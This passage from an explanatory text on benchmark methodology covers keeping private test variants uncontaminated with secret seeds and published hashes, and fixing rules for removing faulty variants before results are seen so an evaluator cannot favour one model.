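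The private variants should be as hard as the public ones. The simplest way is to write and check all the variants together, then choose a random half to publish. Suppose that on both halves, a model trained before publication gets 70% of questions right in every form, while a later model gets 80% on the public half and 65% on the private half. Exposure to the public variants is then a likely explanation for the later model's gap.

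Deterministic generators need extra care, because anyone with the public code and the seed can recreate the "private" variants. The seed for the private half must therefore be secret and hard to guess. A date would be a poor choice. (Atta-Duncan's seed, 20260725, looks like one, which does no harm in a benchmark that is meant to be public.)

The evaluator can publish the hash of the private file in advance and release the file later, so that others can confirm that nobody changed it after seeing the results. If the generator is public, the file should contain a long random string. Otherwise, someone could try seeds until one produced a file with the published hash.

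Running private variants on a company's hosted model sends the company the prompts, so the evaluator has to either trust the company's promises about training or replace the variants regularly, with each replacement counting as a new version of the set.

### Rules fixed before the results

An evaluator who looks for faulty variants only where a favoured model has failed can improve that model's rank without removing any valid variants. Suppose models X and Y each answer 190 of 200 variants correctly. The evaluator reads X's ten failures, finds four faulty variants and removes them. If Y had matched the answer key on all four, X now has 190 out of 196 (96.9%) and Y has 186 out of 196 (94.9%). All four removals may be justified, but the evaluator has not checked Y's failures as carefully.

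To prevent this, the evaluator can decide in advance which variants people will read, what counts as a fault and who decides. The readers shouldn't know which models failed. Thomas and Thomas describe a preregistered protocol of this kind, which required a person's approval before any repair. The change log should give a reason for every removal.

Sometimes the results reveal a fault in the scoring, and keeping to the plan would mean reporting a misleading number. Atta-Duncan had planned to test whether the share of problems a system got right in every form was at least three points below the share it got right in the original form. This was true of all five systems under the strict scoring. After the notation problem was discovered, the paper gave priority to the cleaned-up scores, under which it was true of four. But it kept the strict results in an appendix and didn't present the new analysis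 as the original test, so readers can see what changed and how much it mattered.

Atta-Duncan also calls these choices "protocol-fixed" rather than "preregistered", because the plan predated the comparison of models but wasn't in a public registry. Outsiders have to take the author's word for the date. Depositing the plan, or publishing its hash, before the first run would let them check the date.
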